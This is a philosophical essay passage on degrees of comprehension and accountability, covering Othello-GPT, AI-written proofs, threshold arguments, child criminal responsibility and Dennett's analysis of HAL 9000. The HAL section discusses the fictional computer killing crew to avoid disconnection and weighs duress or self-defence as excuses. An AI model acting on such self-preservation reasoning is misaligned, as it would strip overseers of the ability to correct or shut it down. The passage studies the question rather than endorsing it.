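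The next level is understanding the state of the world, which means connecting concepts into facts and keeping those facts up to date. The best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves, without seeing a board or the rules. It made legal moves even in games that began with an opening the researchers had kept out of its training. They could also read the position of every disc from the model's internal activity if they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. When they changed this internal record of the board, the model made moves that were legal only on the altered board. It relied on the record less towards the end of a game, perhaps because rules of thumb were good enough by then.

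The highest level is principled understanding, which connects many facts through one rule. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is the network that added numbers modulo 113.

The tiers resemble the plateaus on Dennett's slope. Each tier needs a new way of organising information, because adding facts to a list doesn't turn it into a principle. But the tiers rank mechanisms rather than minds. The adding network reaches the top tier, yet it can only do clock arithmetic, and nobody would say that it comprehends more than Claude 3 Sonnet does.

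A large model also uses mechanisms from every tier at once, which Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix". Researchers have found one part of a model that responds to an argument's logical form, and other parts that interfere with it when the premises sound implausible. As a result, the model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit. People have this bias too, but Beckmann and Queloz think we are better at noticing and correcting it. In another experiment, removing certain weights stopped a model from reciting passages of its training text but left most of its logical reasoning intact. The same model can therefore recite one answer and work out the next, and a reader may not be able to tell which it has done.

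This evidence is better than test scores for deciding between degree and kind, because it can reveal different mechanisms behind the same answer. But researchers have traced only a few tasks in this way, and they still argue about how reliable some of their methods are. The experiments show that a model uses its record of the board, but a follower of Searle would say that it is still only shuffling symbols.

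### A player with only one goal

The philosopher Keith Frankish, like Dennett, approached the question by looking at behaviour. Dennett called something an intentional system if we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. He thought that any such system really has those beliefs and desires, whatever is going on inside it.

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac got married, and it correctly answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was that day, and where a fan called Sally should go to see the town where her favourite author married. The chatbot answered all of these sensibly. The only practical way to predict its answers was to suppose that it believed Balzac was married in Berdychiv, so by Dennett's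 standard it believed this, along with millions of other things.

Frankish was much less willing to credit chatbots with desires. People say things because they want to inform, warn or persuade someone, and those wants come from the needs of living, social creatures. A chatbot has no such needs. He compared it to a chess computer, which we can predict perfectly well by supposing that it wants only to play chess. The chatbot wants only to play the "chat game", in which a good move is a reply that is informative, true, relevant and clear. It never really advises or warns anyone. Frankish called such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they believe a great deal and want almost nothing. In terms of Dennett's tower, they have the top floor without the floors below it.

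According to Frankish, Dennett approved of this line. But it poses a problem for Dennett's tower, because his creatures had to climb it one floor at a time. If something can have the abilities of the top floor without those of the lower floors, the floors are not stages of a single ability.

Frankish's conclusion about desires is harder to accept for the AI models of late 2026. Many of them work as agents and can spend hours working on software with little supervision. Dennett's rule was to attribute whatever beliefs and desires are needed to predict what a system will do. We can predict far more of what such an agent does by assuming it wants the program to run than by assuming it wants to chat. Frankish could reply that this is just a longer game, and that the agent still has nothing to gain or lose. He may be right, but his argument would then rest on what the system needs rather than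 on how many goals it has.

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) suggests separating the question of what tasks a model can do reliably from the question of whether it is an agent with its own beliefs and desires. On this view, people who say that models think like humans and people who say that models understand nothing both mistakenly answer one question with evidence about the other.

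### Proofs that nobody had written before

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described them that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The question had been open since the late 1970s and concerns two numbers calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas look almost the same, but there is a fast way to calculate the determinant. The proofs establish that there is no comparable way to calculate the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

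On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, as *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that month. The problem asks whether every transformation of a certain kind on a certain infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of that space within itself. The paper constructs a transformation that doesn't. Computer proof checkers have accepted formal versions of this result.

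These proofs were new, so the models cannot have memorised them. In 2025 Beckmann and Queloz wrote that language models usually found it hard to discover a new principle after training. That is no longer believable as a general rule. A proof is also better evidence of comprehension than a correct prediction, because it consists of reasons. If understanding is an ability, as Ylikoski holds, some AI models understand parts of mathematics very well.

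Some doubt remains, because a proof can be valid however its author came to write it. A machine could write attempts at random and keep any that a proof checker accepted. It would work much as natural selection does, and would be an example of competence without comprehension. But there are so many possible proofs that it would almost certainly never find a good one. A system that succeeds has to be very good at choosing which steps to try, and that is a large part of what we admire in mathematicians. We can't tell from the finished proof how the system chose them.

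Results in mathematics may also make AI look more capable than it is. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. Whether a proof is valid can be verified, while how a town should spend its budget is an open-ended question. Models are easier to train, and their progress is easier to measure, when a computer can mark their answers, so the gap need not mean that they comprehend budgets less than proofs.

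### An uneven profile

The best AI models can prove theorems that a good mathematics student couldn't, and they know something about far more subjects. The student can probably explain better how she reached an answer, although her account isn't entirely reliable. She can also usually use a concept by the time she can define it, whereas the models of 2025 often defined concepts they couldn't use. Later models may or may not have the same weakness. The student also wants to know whether the theorem is true, and it is unclear whether a model wants anything like this.

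As with Pearce and the engineer at Eastgate, each is ahead in some respects, so there is no overall answer to which of them comprehends mathematics more.

The AI in this comparison also combines different systems: a tiny network that could only add, a chatbot already outdated in 2024, several models from 2024 and 2025, and systems from late 2026 that can do mathematical research. A model that proves a famous theorem may or may not describe its own methods accurately. To find out, someone would have to compare its explanations with what happens inside it, as Anthropic's researchers did for 36 + 59.

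## How a difference of degree can carry normative weight

Suppose Dennett was right that comprehension comes in degrees and that no principled line marks where it begins. Someone might conclude that comprehension can't help us decide whom to hold accountable. The argument would go like this:

1. Agents differ in comprehension only by degree.
2. No principled line divides those who comprehend from those who don't.
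3. So a difference in comprehension can't justify treating two agents differently.

A distinction has normative weight when it gives a reason to treat two cases differently, so the argument's conclusion is that a difference in comprehension gives no such reason. If so, we would have no more reason to question an architect about a fallen ledge than to question termites about a fallen mound, and no more reason to blame an adult for starting a fire than to blame a toddler. The argument's first two steps may well be true, but the third doesn't follow from them.

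### What a missing line proves

The argument resembles an ancient puzzle called the sorites, after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. It seems to follow that a million grains aren't a heap either.

We can build the same puzzle out of comprehension. Suppose we can score it from 0 to 1 and that a difference of 0.001 never makes one agent accountable and another not. An agent that scores 0 isn't accountable, so neither is one that scores 0.001, and after a thousand steps neither is one that scores 1. But an agent that scores 1 is accountable, so one that scores 0.999 is too, and after a thousand steps so is one that scores 0. The same assumption implies both that nobody is accountable and that everybody is, so it must fail somewhere.

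The assumption looks true because we consider it one step at a time. An error of 0.001 in each step is too small to notice, but a thousand such errors add up to 1. Hardly any philosophers conclude that there are no heaps, though they still disagree about the details. Some think there is an exact line that nobody can discover, while others think statements about borderline cases are neither true nor false, or are true to a degree.

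The continuum fallacy is the mistake of denying that two ends of a scale differ because no point on the scale divides them. Dennett's deliberately bad argument that there are no mammals commits this fallacy.

A difference of degree can be large enough to matter. A stubbed toe and a severe burn differ in how much they hurt, and a nurse who has time for only one patient has an excellent reason to see the patient with the burn first.

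The lack of a sharp line does show, more modestly, that if two agents score 0.499 and 0.501 and nothing special happens at 0.5, we need a good reason to punish one and not the other. Whether that is a problem depends on how we use the scale.

### Sliding scales, thresholds and ranges

The most direct way to use a graded property is to make treatment proportional to it. English courts do this with damages. If a passenger was injured because they weren't wearing a seat belt, the court usually reduces their compensation by a quarter. It can make a larger reduction for someone who contributed more to the harm.

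We can also set a threshold, a point on the scale at which a rule starts to treat cases differently. An exam's pass mark and the legal alcohol limit for drivers are both thresholds.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls suggested that people are entitled to equal justice because they share a range property, which is a property that everything within a certain range has equally. Being inside a circle is a range property, because a point near the centre is no more inside the circle than a point near the edge. People can form an idea of what makes a life good, and they have a sense of justice. They have these capacities to different extents, but anyone with the minimum "is owed all the guarantees of justice" (quoted in Floris 2023, *Contingency, arbitrariness, and the basis of moral equality*).

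*On the Idea of Degrees of Moral Status* (Timmer, 2023) distinguishes thresholds from range properties, which are easy to confuse because a range needs a boundary. Moral status is how much a being matters for its own sake. The paper divides the scale of whatever property confers it into ranges separated by thresholds. Within some ranges, a being's status rises as it has more of the property, and within others it stays level. So someone can accept a threshold without agreeing that everyone above it is equal.

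Suppose three agents score 0.49, 0.51 and 0.9 for the kind of comprehension that bears on some act, and the threshold is 0.5. Here is how accountable each would be under three rules, from 0 for not at all to 1 for fully:

| Rule | Agent at 0.49 | Agent at 0.51 | Agent at 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step: 0 below the threshold, 1 above it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Proportional: the same as the score | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.9 |
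| Mixed: 0.9 × the score, plus 0.1 above the threshold | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.91 |

The step rule makes scoring above 0.5 a range property. It gives the second and third agents an accountability of 1, though their scores differ by 0.39, and gives the first agent 0, though it scores only 0.02 below the second. The rule also magnifies scoring errors. If an examiner marks the second agent 0.02 too low, its accountability falls from 1 to 0, whereas under the mixed rule it falls by about 0.12.

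The proportional rule never exaggerates a small difference, but it is useless when we need a yes or a no, as when a jury must either convict or acquit.

All three rules give comprehension normative weight without needing a principled line. The step and mixed rules still need a line, and someone has to choose where it goes.

### How big should the jump be?

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) describes the "arbitrariness objection", which arises wherever a being's moral status depends on having enough of some property, such as rationality. If the threshold is 0.5, a being at 0.5 has enough and a being at 0.48 doesn't, yet nobody can say why that tiny difference should matter.

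The usual answer is that the threshold is vague but not arbitrary, meaning that its boundary is blurred but we can justify placing it roughly where we do. For example, we can't say exactly where tallness begins, but we can say that the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal is tall.

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* gives two reasons why this answer fails. A vague zone also has edges, so we can ask why it begins at 0.45 and not at 0.44. And vagueness is more acceptable when little depends on it. It does no harm when a parent tells a child to play outside until dark, but it is a poor basis for deciding who has rights.

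A sharp line isn't always arbitrary. Physics explains why water freezes at 0°C, and an exam has a definite pass mark because the examiners chose one. But no law of nature fixes how much rationality a being needs to have moral status, and we shouldn't settle it by agreement, since people have often agreed to treat others as inferior.

The paper's solution is to accept that the threshold is arbitrary and make less depend on it. On this "moderate discontinuity" view, crossing the threshold can raise a being's status only moderately. If two beings on opposite sides differ greatly in status, that must be mainly because they are far apart on the scale. The opposing, strong view allows a large jump. In the paper's example of the strong view, the threshold is at 5, a being that scores 4 has a moral status of 4, and a being that scores 6 has a moral status of 10.

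Under the table's moderate mixed rule, the agents at 0.49 and 0.9 differ in accountability by about 0.47. The threshold contributes 0.1 of that, and the distance between their scores contributes the rest, nearly four-fifths. Under the step rule, the threshold accounts for the whole difference.

A moderate rule can also treat everyone above the threshold equally. Suppose accountability rises steadily from 0, reaches 1 at the threshold and stays at 1 above it. The three agents would then get 0.98, 1 and 1. Accountability never jumps, and the second and third agents are treated equally, but the first is treated almost the same as them.

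That last feature is hard to reconcile with the common belief that all people have equal moral status, far higher than any animal's. Imagine a dolphin just below the threshold, a three-year-old child just above it and an adult well above it. Without a large jump in status at the threshold, the child's status is close to the dolphin's. If the adult and the child are equal, then the adult is also close to the dolphin, and if the adult is far above the dolphin, then the adult is also far above the child. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* concludes that people don't matter far more than dolphins. Someone who is surer of human superiority than of this argument will accept the large jump instead, but must still explain what justifies it.

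### Why wouldn't more count for more?

Even if we could justify the threshold, we would still have to explain why differences above it don't matter. In *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, Arneson (1999) imagines a theory on which height determines moral status and anyone over six feet tall is a first-class citizen. He asks why, if being taller is better, people well over six feet don't rank above those barely over it.

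Arneson made the same complaint about Rawls. One person can be more committed to fairness than another, or better at working out what is fair. Rawls gave no good reason to ignore such differences above the minimum, and never said what the minimum was. Kirby (2024), in *The Problem of Basic Equality*, borrows Arneson's phrase "pressure of reason" for the presumption that if having some of a property gives a being worth, having more of it gives more worth. Defenders of equality may be able to overcome this presumption, but they need an argument.

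Rawls did offer a reason for ignoring differences in the capacity for justice above the minimum. He compared a greater capacity to any other natural talent, which people get by luck and so can't use to claim a higher status. Floris replies that people also reach the minimum by luck, so if luck makes the differences above it irrelevant, it should make the minimum irrelevant as well.

Replacing a property that comes in degrees with one that doesn't can leave out what seemed important. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested that persons differ from other creatures in wanting some of their own desires, and not others, to move them to act. An addict, for example, may crave a drug but want not to act on the craving. A creature either has wants of this kind or it doesn't. Arneson's counterexample is a deer that, when in heat, feels a passing revulsion against its ordinary desire to graze. The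 deer briefly has the required kind of want, but without the reflection that made such wants seem important. This hardly makes it a person while the rest of the herd are animals.

Another option is to count any amount of the property as enough, which removes the need to choose a threshold. Kirby calls a property of this kind a bare property, such as having some length as opposed to being longer than ten metres. But Arneson imagines a creature that sets itself a goal three times in its life, once a decade, and each time the goal is to have lunch. If any amount of rational choice gives full status, this creature has the same status as we do.

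The best reply to Arneson's question about height is that some properties matter because they enable us to do something, and having more than we need for that makes no difference. A non-swimmer is safe in a pool if she can stand with her head above the water. A taller person is no safer from drowning there. The depth of the pool explains both why there is a threshold and why height above it doesn't matter.

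Sometimes people need only a certain level of comprehension to be accountable, and comprehending more doesn't make them more to blame. A professor of ethics understands better than a plumber why it is wrong to break someone's window for fun, but both understand it well enough not to do it, so we have no reason to blame the professor more. In other cases, greater comprehension does increase blame. An electrician who leaves a live wire hanging out of a wall is more to blame than a tenant who does the same, because the electrician knows exactly what the wire can do.

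### From moral status to accountability

These arguments mostly concern whose interests matter and how much, which is a separate question from who should answer for an act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, most people give a seven-year-old full moral status but still think it right to override some of her choices for her own good. Delon (2024) observes in *Letting Animals Off the Hook* that we are reluctant to hold the children in a playground morally responsible, although they are plainly agents. Nobody thinks the children's interests matter less because we excuse them.

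Accountability can follow the same rules. It can be proportional to comprehension, begin at a threshold, or stay constant across a range. The arbitrariness and variation objections also apply to accountability, but they are less damaging there.

The variation objection is most serious for people who want everyone above the threshold to be equal, and few people want that for blame. We already think an adult who misunderstood a warning deserves less blame than one who understood and ignored it, and we can say so without implying that either is worth less as a person. So we can let accountability vary above the threshold and avoid the dilemma about the dolphin, the child and the adult.

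Agreement is also a more acceptable basis for a line about accountability. There are excellent reasons for everyone in a country to drive on the same side of the road, even though there is no natural reason to choose the left over the right. People likewise need to know in advance what they may have to answer for, and courts need to treat like cases alike. Those are good reasons to have a line even if no one can justify its exact position.

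This defence doesn't justify drawing the line just anywhere. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* uses the voting age as an example. Three is obviously too young and thirty too old, and we may be able to narrow the choice to somewhere between 16 and 21 before we have to pick arbitrarily. A legislature that picked thirty couldn't defend its choice by saying that every line is arbitrary.

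Caution also works differently for moral status and accountability. If we aren't sure whether a creature has moral status, it is usually more cautious to treat it as though it had. But accountability brings burdens, so when we doubt whether an agent understood enough, it is usually more cautious to excuse it. Excusing it may mean that nobody answers for a harm someone has suffered.

### When is a child old enough to be guilty?

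The criminal law on children is the clearest test of these ideas, because courts are meant to judge children by their degree of comprehension. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in 1769 that guilt depends less on a person's age than on "the strength of the delinquent's understanding and judgment". Children gain that understanding gradually and at different rates, but courts still have to decide whether to convict them.

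The simplest solution is a fixed age. In England and Wales, a child under ten cannot be guilty of a crime. A 2019 Act raised Scotland's age of criminal responsibility from eight to twelve. The Australian Capital Territory raised its own to fourteen in 2025, with exceptions for some very serious offences committed at twelve or thirteen.

A fixed age of criminal responsibility is a step rule, and the arbitrariness objection applies to it especially plainly. Australia's Northern Territory raised the age from ten to twelve in 2023 and lowered it to ten again in 2024. An eleven-year-old could have been found guilty of stealing a bicycle before the first change or after the second, but not between them. Eleven-year-olds understood theft no better or worse over this period, although the voters and the government had changed.

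Age is also only a rough guide to comprehension, so the rule predictably gets some children wrong. Some nine-year-olds know perfectly well that they shouldn't set fire to a shed, and some twelve-year-olds with learning disabilities don't know this.

From the 1960s until 1998, English law combined fixed ages with a direct test of what the child knew. Courts could not convict a child under ten. They presumed that a child aged ten to thirteen was *doli incapax*, roughly "incapable of wrongdoing". To get a conviction, the prosecution had to prove that the child had known the act was seriously wrong, as opposed to merely naughty. From fourteen, the presumption no longer applied.

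This is very close to what Arneson calls a thick line. Beings below its lower edge clearly don't qualify, those above its upper edge clearly do, and the status of those in between is indeterminate. He objected that the placement of the line still seems arbitrary. The law's edges at ten and fourteen were also a matter of choice, but each edge made a smaller difference than a single line would have. Before ten, a child could never be guilty. From ten, a child could be guilty only with proof of understanding, and from fourteen that proof was no longer required.

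The rule had fixed ages at both ends, but courts applied something like a sliding scale between them. In *C v DPP* (1995), the House of Lords, then the highest court, explained that guilty knowledge is generally easier to prove the older the child is and the more obviously wrong the act.

The same case shows how hard it is to test comprehension after the event. A twelve-year-old boy had been tampering with a motorcycle and ran away when the police arrived. The Lords held that running away did little to prove he knew he was doing something seriously wrong, because children also run when they have only been naughty. As Dennett pointed out about the weaverbird and the child who copies its nest, the same behaviour can come from very different degrees of understanding.

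The Australian High Court made the test stricter in *RP v The Queen* (2016). It held that prosecutors can't prove a child's understanding just by pointing out how obviously wrong the act was. They also need evidence about the child, such as their upbringing and education. This makes sense if the question is what this child understood, because an act that is obviously wrong to an adult may not be obviously wrong to a ten-year-old.

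A lower court in *C v DPP* raised one of the two serious objections to such a test. Children who have had little moral education are more likely to commit crimes and also more likely to be found incapable, so the test excuses the children whom the law most needs to reach. But this is an objection to excusing anyone for not understanding, including adults. If a child didn't know that an act was seriously wrong, the likelihood of the child doing it again is a good reason for someone to step in, but it is hard to see why it makes the child more guilty.

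The United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child raised the other objection in 2019. It found that individual assessment leaves much to the courts' discretion and leads to discrimination in practice, and it recommended a fixed age of at least fourteen with no exceptions. A judge may more readily attribute adult calculation to a child from a poor or unfamiliar background, while a fixed age applies to every child in the same way. The strongest argument for a step rule is that, although comprehension is what matters, a cruder measure such as age may track it more fairly than people who try to judge it directly.

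England and Wales kept the age of criminal responsibility at ten but removed a protection for young children. The Crime and Disorder Act 1998 abolished the presumption that a child aged ten to thirteen did not understand that his act was seriously wrong. When a twelve-year-old argued that he could still raise his lack of understanding as a defence, the House of Lords ruled in *R v JTB* (2009) that the Act had abolished that too. Prosecutors must still prove whatever intention the offence requires, so the child has to have understood what he was doing, but they don't have to prove that he understood it was seriously wrong. A ten-year-old can therefore be guilty in England of an act that a court might excuse in a part of Australia that kept both the presumption and the age of ten.

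English courts do take comprehension into account when they choose a sentence. The Sentencing Council's guideline for children, in force since 2017, suggests roughly half to two-thirds of the adult sentence for those aged fifteen to seventeen, and less for younger children. It also treats a child's emotional and developmental age as at least as important as their chronological age. The law as a whole therefore works more like the mixed rule than the step rule. But the jump at age ten is still large, because a conviction can affect a child for years, however short the sentence.

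The test of whether a child knows that an act is seriously wrong also has no sharp cutoff. A child may know that setting fires gets people into terrible trouble but not realise that somebody might be asleep in the building. Another may realise this but not understand that death is permanent. A court has to decide how much understanding is enough, and lawyers have worked with such decisions for centuries without concluding that children and adults understand equally well.

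### Dennett's defence of drawn lines

Dennett accepted the first two steps of the argument against using comprehension to decide accountability, but not the third. In an interview with the journalist Ronald Bailey for *Reason*, he said that many people fear evolution because they think it would leave them without freedom or responsibility. He had written *Freedom Evolves* (2003) to show the opposite. The objection therefore applies to a conclusion that others draw from gradualism, not to Dennett's.

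Dennett had already defended something like a threshold in *Elbow Room* (1984). People start life with different temperaments and upbringings, so it can seem unfair to hold them all to one standard. Dennett imagined a race in which runners born in January start a yard ahead of those born in February, and so on through the year. This would be unfair in a hundred-yard dash but would hardly matter in a marathon, because each runner will have plenty of other good and bad luck. He also thought that moral development is more like learning a first language than like a race. Some children find it easier than others, but nearly all reach a plateau where they can speak well enough.

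In *On Failures of Freedom and the Fear of Science*, Dennett (2003) described two thresholds. Children cross the first when their caregivers succeed in turning them into communicators who can ask for and give reasons. The second is the threshold of moral responsibility, and he argued that large differences in talent have little effect on who reaches it. Few people can be a Shakespeare or a Bach, but almost everyone can learn to read and write well enough to be an informed citizen. This is the swimming-pool answer to Arneson, that what counts is having enough ability for the job.

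*Freedom Evolves* deals with a fear that Dennett called "creeping exculpation". Each time scientists discover another cause of bad behaviour, it seems that we should excuse a few more people, and nothing seems to stop this until we have excused everyone. The reasoning has the form of a sorites. Dennett answered that people have good reasons to resist this spread of excuses, because those whom others hold responsible also get the freedom to sign contracts, drive cars and make promises that others will believe.

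Dennett explained what sort of line he had in mind in *Dennett Review of "Against Moral Responsibility"* (2012), about a book by the philosopher Bruce Waller. Waller had observed that nature contains no well-defined boundary between those who are responsible and those who are not. Dennett agreed, but said that people draw sharp boundaries so that they can do things together. In baseball, a ball hit 350 feet may be a home run when one hit 348 feet is an easy catch. Nobody thinks the two hits differ much, or that home runs should therefore be abolished. Many places don't let anyone drive before the age of sixteen, a rule Dennett called both arbitrary and fair, although some fifteen-year-olds would drive better than some adults.

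He thought such rules are fair because the people who live under them have negotiated them and can keep revising them. If almost everybody agrees to play a game, it is probably about as fair as anyone could make it. This explains well why a line can be arbitrary without being unjust, but it works better for baseball than for criminal law, because nobody has to play baseball. The eleven-year-olds of the Northern Territory had no vote on whether they could be guilty of crimes, and they couldn't opt out of the law.

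Waller accepted that most people reach a plateau on which they can take charge of their lives, and that they benefit from doing so. His main objection was that this doesn't make them deserve blame when things go wrong, because they didn't choose the abilities or the upbringing that got them there. Dennett replied that luck may average out. In a population of 300 million, he suggested, there might be 3 million people whose early luck, good or bad, snowballed, while for everyone else a bad start was no more likely to end badly than well. He offered these numbers to show that the idea isn't absurd, and gave no evidence that they are right. Even if they are, luck doesn't average out for the people whose early bad luck snowballed.

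One reply in *Exchange on Waller's "Against Moral Responsibility"* accepts that we have to hold people responsible to keep them in line, but not that the unfortunate deserve all the punishment they get. Dennett's view was closer to this than it sounds. He wanted to keep the word "deserve", but he justified the practice of holding people responsible by its good results and rejected the idea of guilt in the eyes of God. Both sides could therefore draw the line for holding people responsible in the same place, but they would disagree about what we are entitled to feel towards the people above it.

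Dennett's account also fits what parents do. In Tufts Now's *Do We Deserve Our Punishments and Our Rewards*, he says every parent must decide how lenient to be and when to draw the line. A parent may make a five-year-old apologise for hitting another child before she fully understands why hitting is wrong, partly because having to apologise helps her understand. Parents can therefore expect slightly more of a child than she comprehends, as long as the penalty for failing is small. A criminal court can do this much less, because its penalties are severe and it usually sees the child only after something has gone badly wrong.

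## Whether a model could itself be accountable

Dennett thought that people become responsible once they understand enough, and he saw no reason in principle why a machine could never do so. In his essay *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), which the MIT Press republished online as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020), he tried this idea out on HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Two astronauts, Frank Poole and Dave Bowman, discuss disconnecting HAL because it seems to be malfunctioning. HAL kills Poole and three hibernating crew members, and Bowman then disconnects it.

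### A guilty mind without feelings

Dennett began with a real death in 1981, when a faulty robotic arm at a Kawasaki factory in Japan pushed a repairman into a gear-cutting machine, which crushed him. The man hadn't followed the instructions for shutting the arm down. Machines kill workers somewhere every day, but a newspaper in Philadelphia reported this accident. Dennett thought it made the news because people believed a robot might have a mind, and might therefore be capable of murder.

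A machine wouldn't be innocent of murder merely because it felt nothing. Murder requires *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". The definition Dennett used lists purpose, belief and negligence as forms of it, but doesn't mention feelings. A murderer who feels no remorse is no less guilty, and Dennett thought that Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, could have a guilty mind too.

Some software already had purposes and beliefs in a thin sense. In 1996 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in the first game of their match. With its king under attack, Deep Blue calculated that it had time to capture a stray pawn, a move its designers would never have dared to make. Dennett therefore credited Deep Blue with winning the game, just as we credit Kasparov, and not his teachers, with winning the match.

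Deep Blue couldn't deserve blame, however, because nothing it could do was wrong. It had no way to cheat and knew of nothing beyond the board. A human grandmaster might do wrong just by winning, if losing the game would have saved a life. To face such a choice, Deep Blue would have to take in the wider world and manage many more tasks. Dennett thought it would then need to monitor its own thinking for obsessions, oversights and bad habits. That would make it a higher-order intentional system, one with beliefs and desires about its own or others' beliefs and desires. He considered this necessary for moral responsibility.

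There is little point in criticising an agent that can't consider its own habits, because it can't ask whether it ought to change them. Deep Blue never searched the same line of play twice, but its designers had built in that habit, and it could neither examine nor drop it.

HAL, by contrast, says it has never seen anything quite like a certain fault and can't get rid of a suspicion about the mission. It also assures Bowman that it is still full of enthusiasm and wants to help him. Dennett noted that anything able to make such statements sincerely is also able to make them deceitfully.

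Current models have some higher-order capacities. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) reviews experiments in which models estimated how much they knew, predicted their own behaviour in imaginary situations and described tendencies that researchers had trained into them. In another experiment, a researcher inserted the representation of a concept into a model's internal activity, and the model could sometimes report it. These reports were very unreliable, as was Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59.

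A morally responsible machine would also need some knowledge of human life. A computer that didn't know people need to breathe couldn't murder an astronaut by cutting off his air supply. Dennett asked only for "a modicum" of understanding or empathy, because we hold many people responsible who are very bad at imagining themselves in someone else's position. He set a low threshold and ignored most differences above it.

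Dennett expected machines to acquire this knowledge by growing up in a body, and his leading candidate was Cog, a humanoid robot then under construction at MIT. Today's language models learned about human life mostly from text instead. He was wrong about the engineering, but his argument still holds because he had said that a body was only a practical requirement.

### HAL's excuses

An agent that meets these conditions is a candidate for blame, but it may still have an excuse. A termite needs no excuse because it isn't a candidate. Dennett examined whether some of the excuses we accept from people applied to HAL.

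HAL might have gone insane. In the film, Bowman says HAL acts as though it has emotions, but he doubts anyone can truthfully say whether it does. Dennett thought a machine in HAL's position would have good use for something like emotions, states that seize its attention and reorder its priorities, and that these could go wrong as ours do. If a blown fuse or the strain of the mission had disrupted those states, he thought HAL should get a verdict of diminished responsibility.

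HAL might also be excused if its trainers had brainwashed it. All education shapes the pupil, so it is hard to say where teaching ends and brainwashing begins. Dennett's test was whether the agent could still think for itself, which meant responding to new evidence and argument. The same excuse could obviously be offered for language models, since companies train them to behave in particular ways. By Dennett's test, training excuses a model only if it has left the model unable to respond to reasons that ought to influence it.

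There is little evidence that HAL was in such a state. It made a mistake, although its series was supposedly incapable of error. Dennett thought this supposed infallibility was the weakest point in the story, because any computer that takes shortcuts to save time, as HAL must, will sometimes be wrong.

HAL's best excuse was duress. Bowman only moved its memory units out of its reach and didn't destroy them, so Dennett considered the disconnection an assault and not a murder. But HAL may not have known that anyone could revive it. If it thought it was about to die, it might have killed in self-defence, and we might blame its trainers for not explaining the difference. This defence works less well for the killing of the three crew members who were asleep. HAL might also have believed that the mission would fail without it. Dennett gave no verdict and ended by asking what we would do in its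 place.

Duress excuses people because they respond rationally to a very good reason, unlike insanity and brainwashing, which excuse people who can't respond properly to reasons. So an agent that comprehends more isn't always more to blame.

### Noticing reasons and acting on them

Dennett's test for brainwashing resembles a theory that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in 1998. They held that people are responsible for an act only if whatever produced it, such as their ordinary deliberation, was responsive to reasons. Reasons-responsiveness combines receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons for and against an act, including some moral ones, with reactivity, the capacity to act on those reasons.

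*Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) explains why recognising one reason isn't enough for receptivity. Suppose Eric sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket, but doesn't see a price of $2,000 as one. He doesn't seem to grasp what is wrong with paying $1,000. A receptive person recognises reasons in a pattern that other people can make sense of. The models that could define a rhyme scheme but not use it failed a similar test.

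Fischer and Ravizza's requirement for reactivity is much weaker. A person meets it if, in at least one possible situation, the same process would have led them to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. A woman who ignores every appeal to get off the sofa still meets it if she would get up for a fire.

These are minimum conditions, and Coates and Swenson try to explain how people who meet them can still differ in how much blame they deserve. They imagine that two friends, Marcia and Thomas, each promised to pick you up from the airport but didn't come. Marcia was depressed and couldn't get off the couch. Thomas was watching a film he had already seen many times. Both knew they ought to go, and both would have left home to escape a fire or collect a million dollars. But Thomas would also have left if there had been something duller on television, while only a drastic change would have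 moved Marcia. Coates and Swenson conclude that Thomas was more reactive and is more to blame, because they think people are more responsible for failing to do the right thing when a smaller change would have led them to do it.

Receptivity can vary too. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, have each robbed a shop. A security camera would have deterred either of them, so they are about equally reactive in that respect. But Alexandra is sensitive to fewer of the reasons against robbery and has less experience weighing them, so she deserves less blame.

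A small example shows how this might work. Suppose a woman and a twelve-year-old boy each light a bonfire to get rid of some leaves. As a reason for lighting it, clearing the leaves has a weight of 3. There are four reasons against:

| Reason against the fire | Weight | Does the woman notice it? | Does the boy notice it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The landlord has forbidden fires | 1 | Yes | Yes |
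| Smoke will spoil the neighbours' washing | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| The wind could carry sparks to a shed | 3 | Yes | No |
| Someone is asleep in the shed | 5 | Yes | No |

The reasons the woman notices against lighting the fire have a total weight of 10, and those the boy notices have a fifth of that. She lights it although the reasons she can see count against it by 10 to 3. The reasons he can see favour it by 3 to 2, so his choice is fairly sensible given what he has noticed. If he had also noticed the wind, the reasons he could see would have been 5 to 3 against. He would then be to blame for risking the shed, but not for risking a life.

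The weights matter a great deal. The boy notices half of the reasons if we count them, but only a fifth if we weigh them. Coates and Swenson offer no formula for setting the weights, and there is no agreed list of them.

If the woman had seen only what the boy saw, we would probably still blame her more than him for carelessness, because we expect an adult to check which way the wind is blowing. Coates and Swenson raise a similar problem about racists, who may be unable to see the reasons for treating people equally but still seem to deserve blame. One answer is that adults have had many chances to learn better, but this is harder to apply to a model, whose developers chose what it learned.

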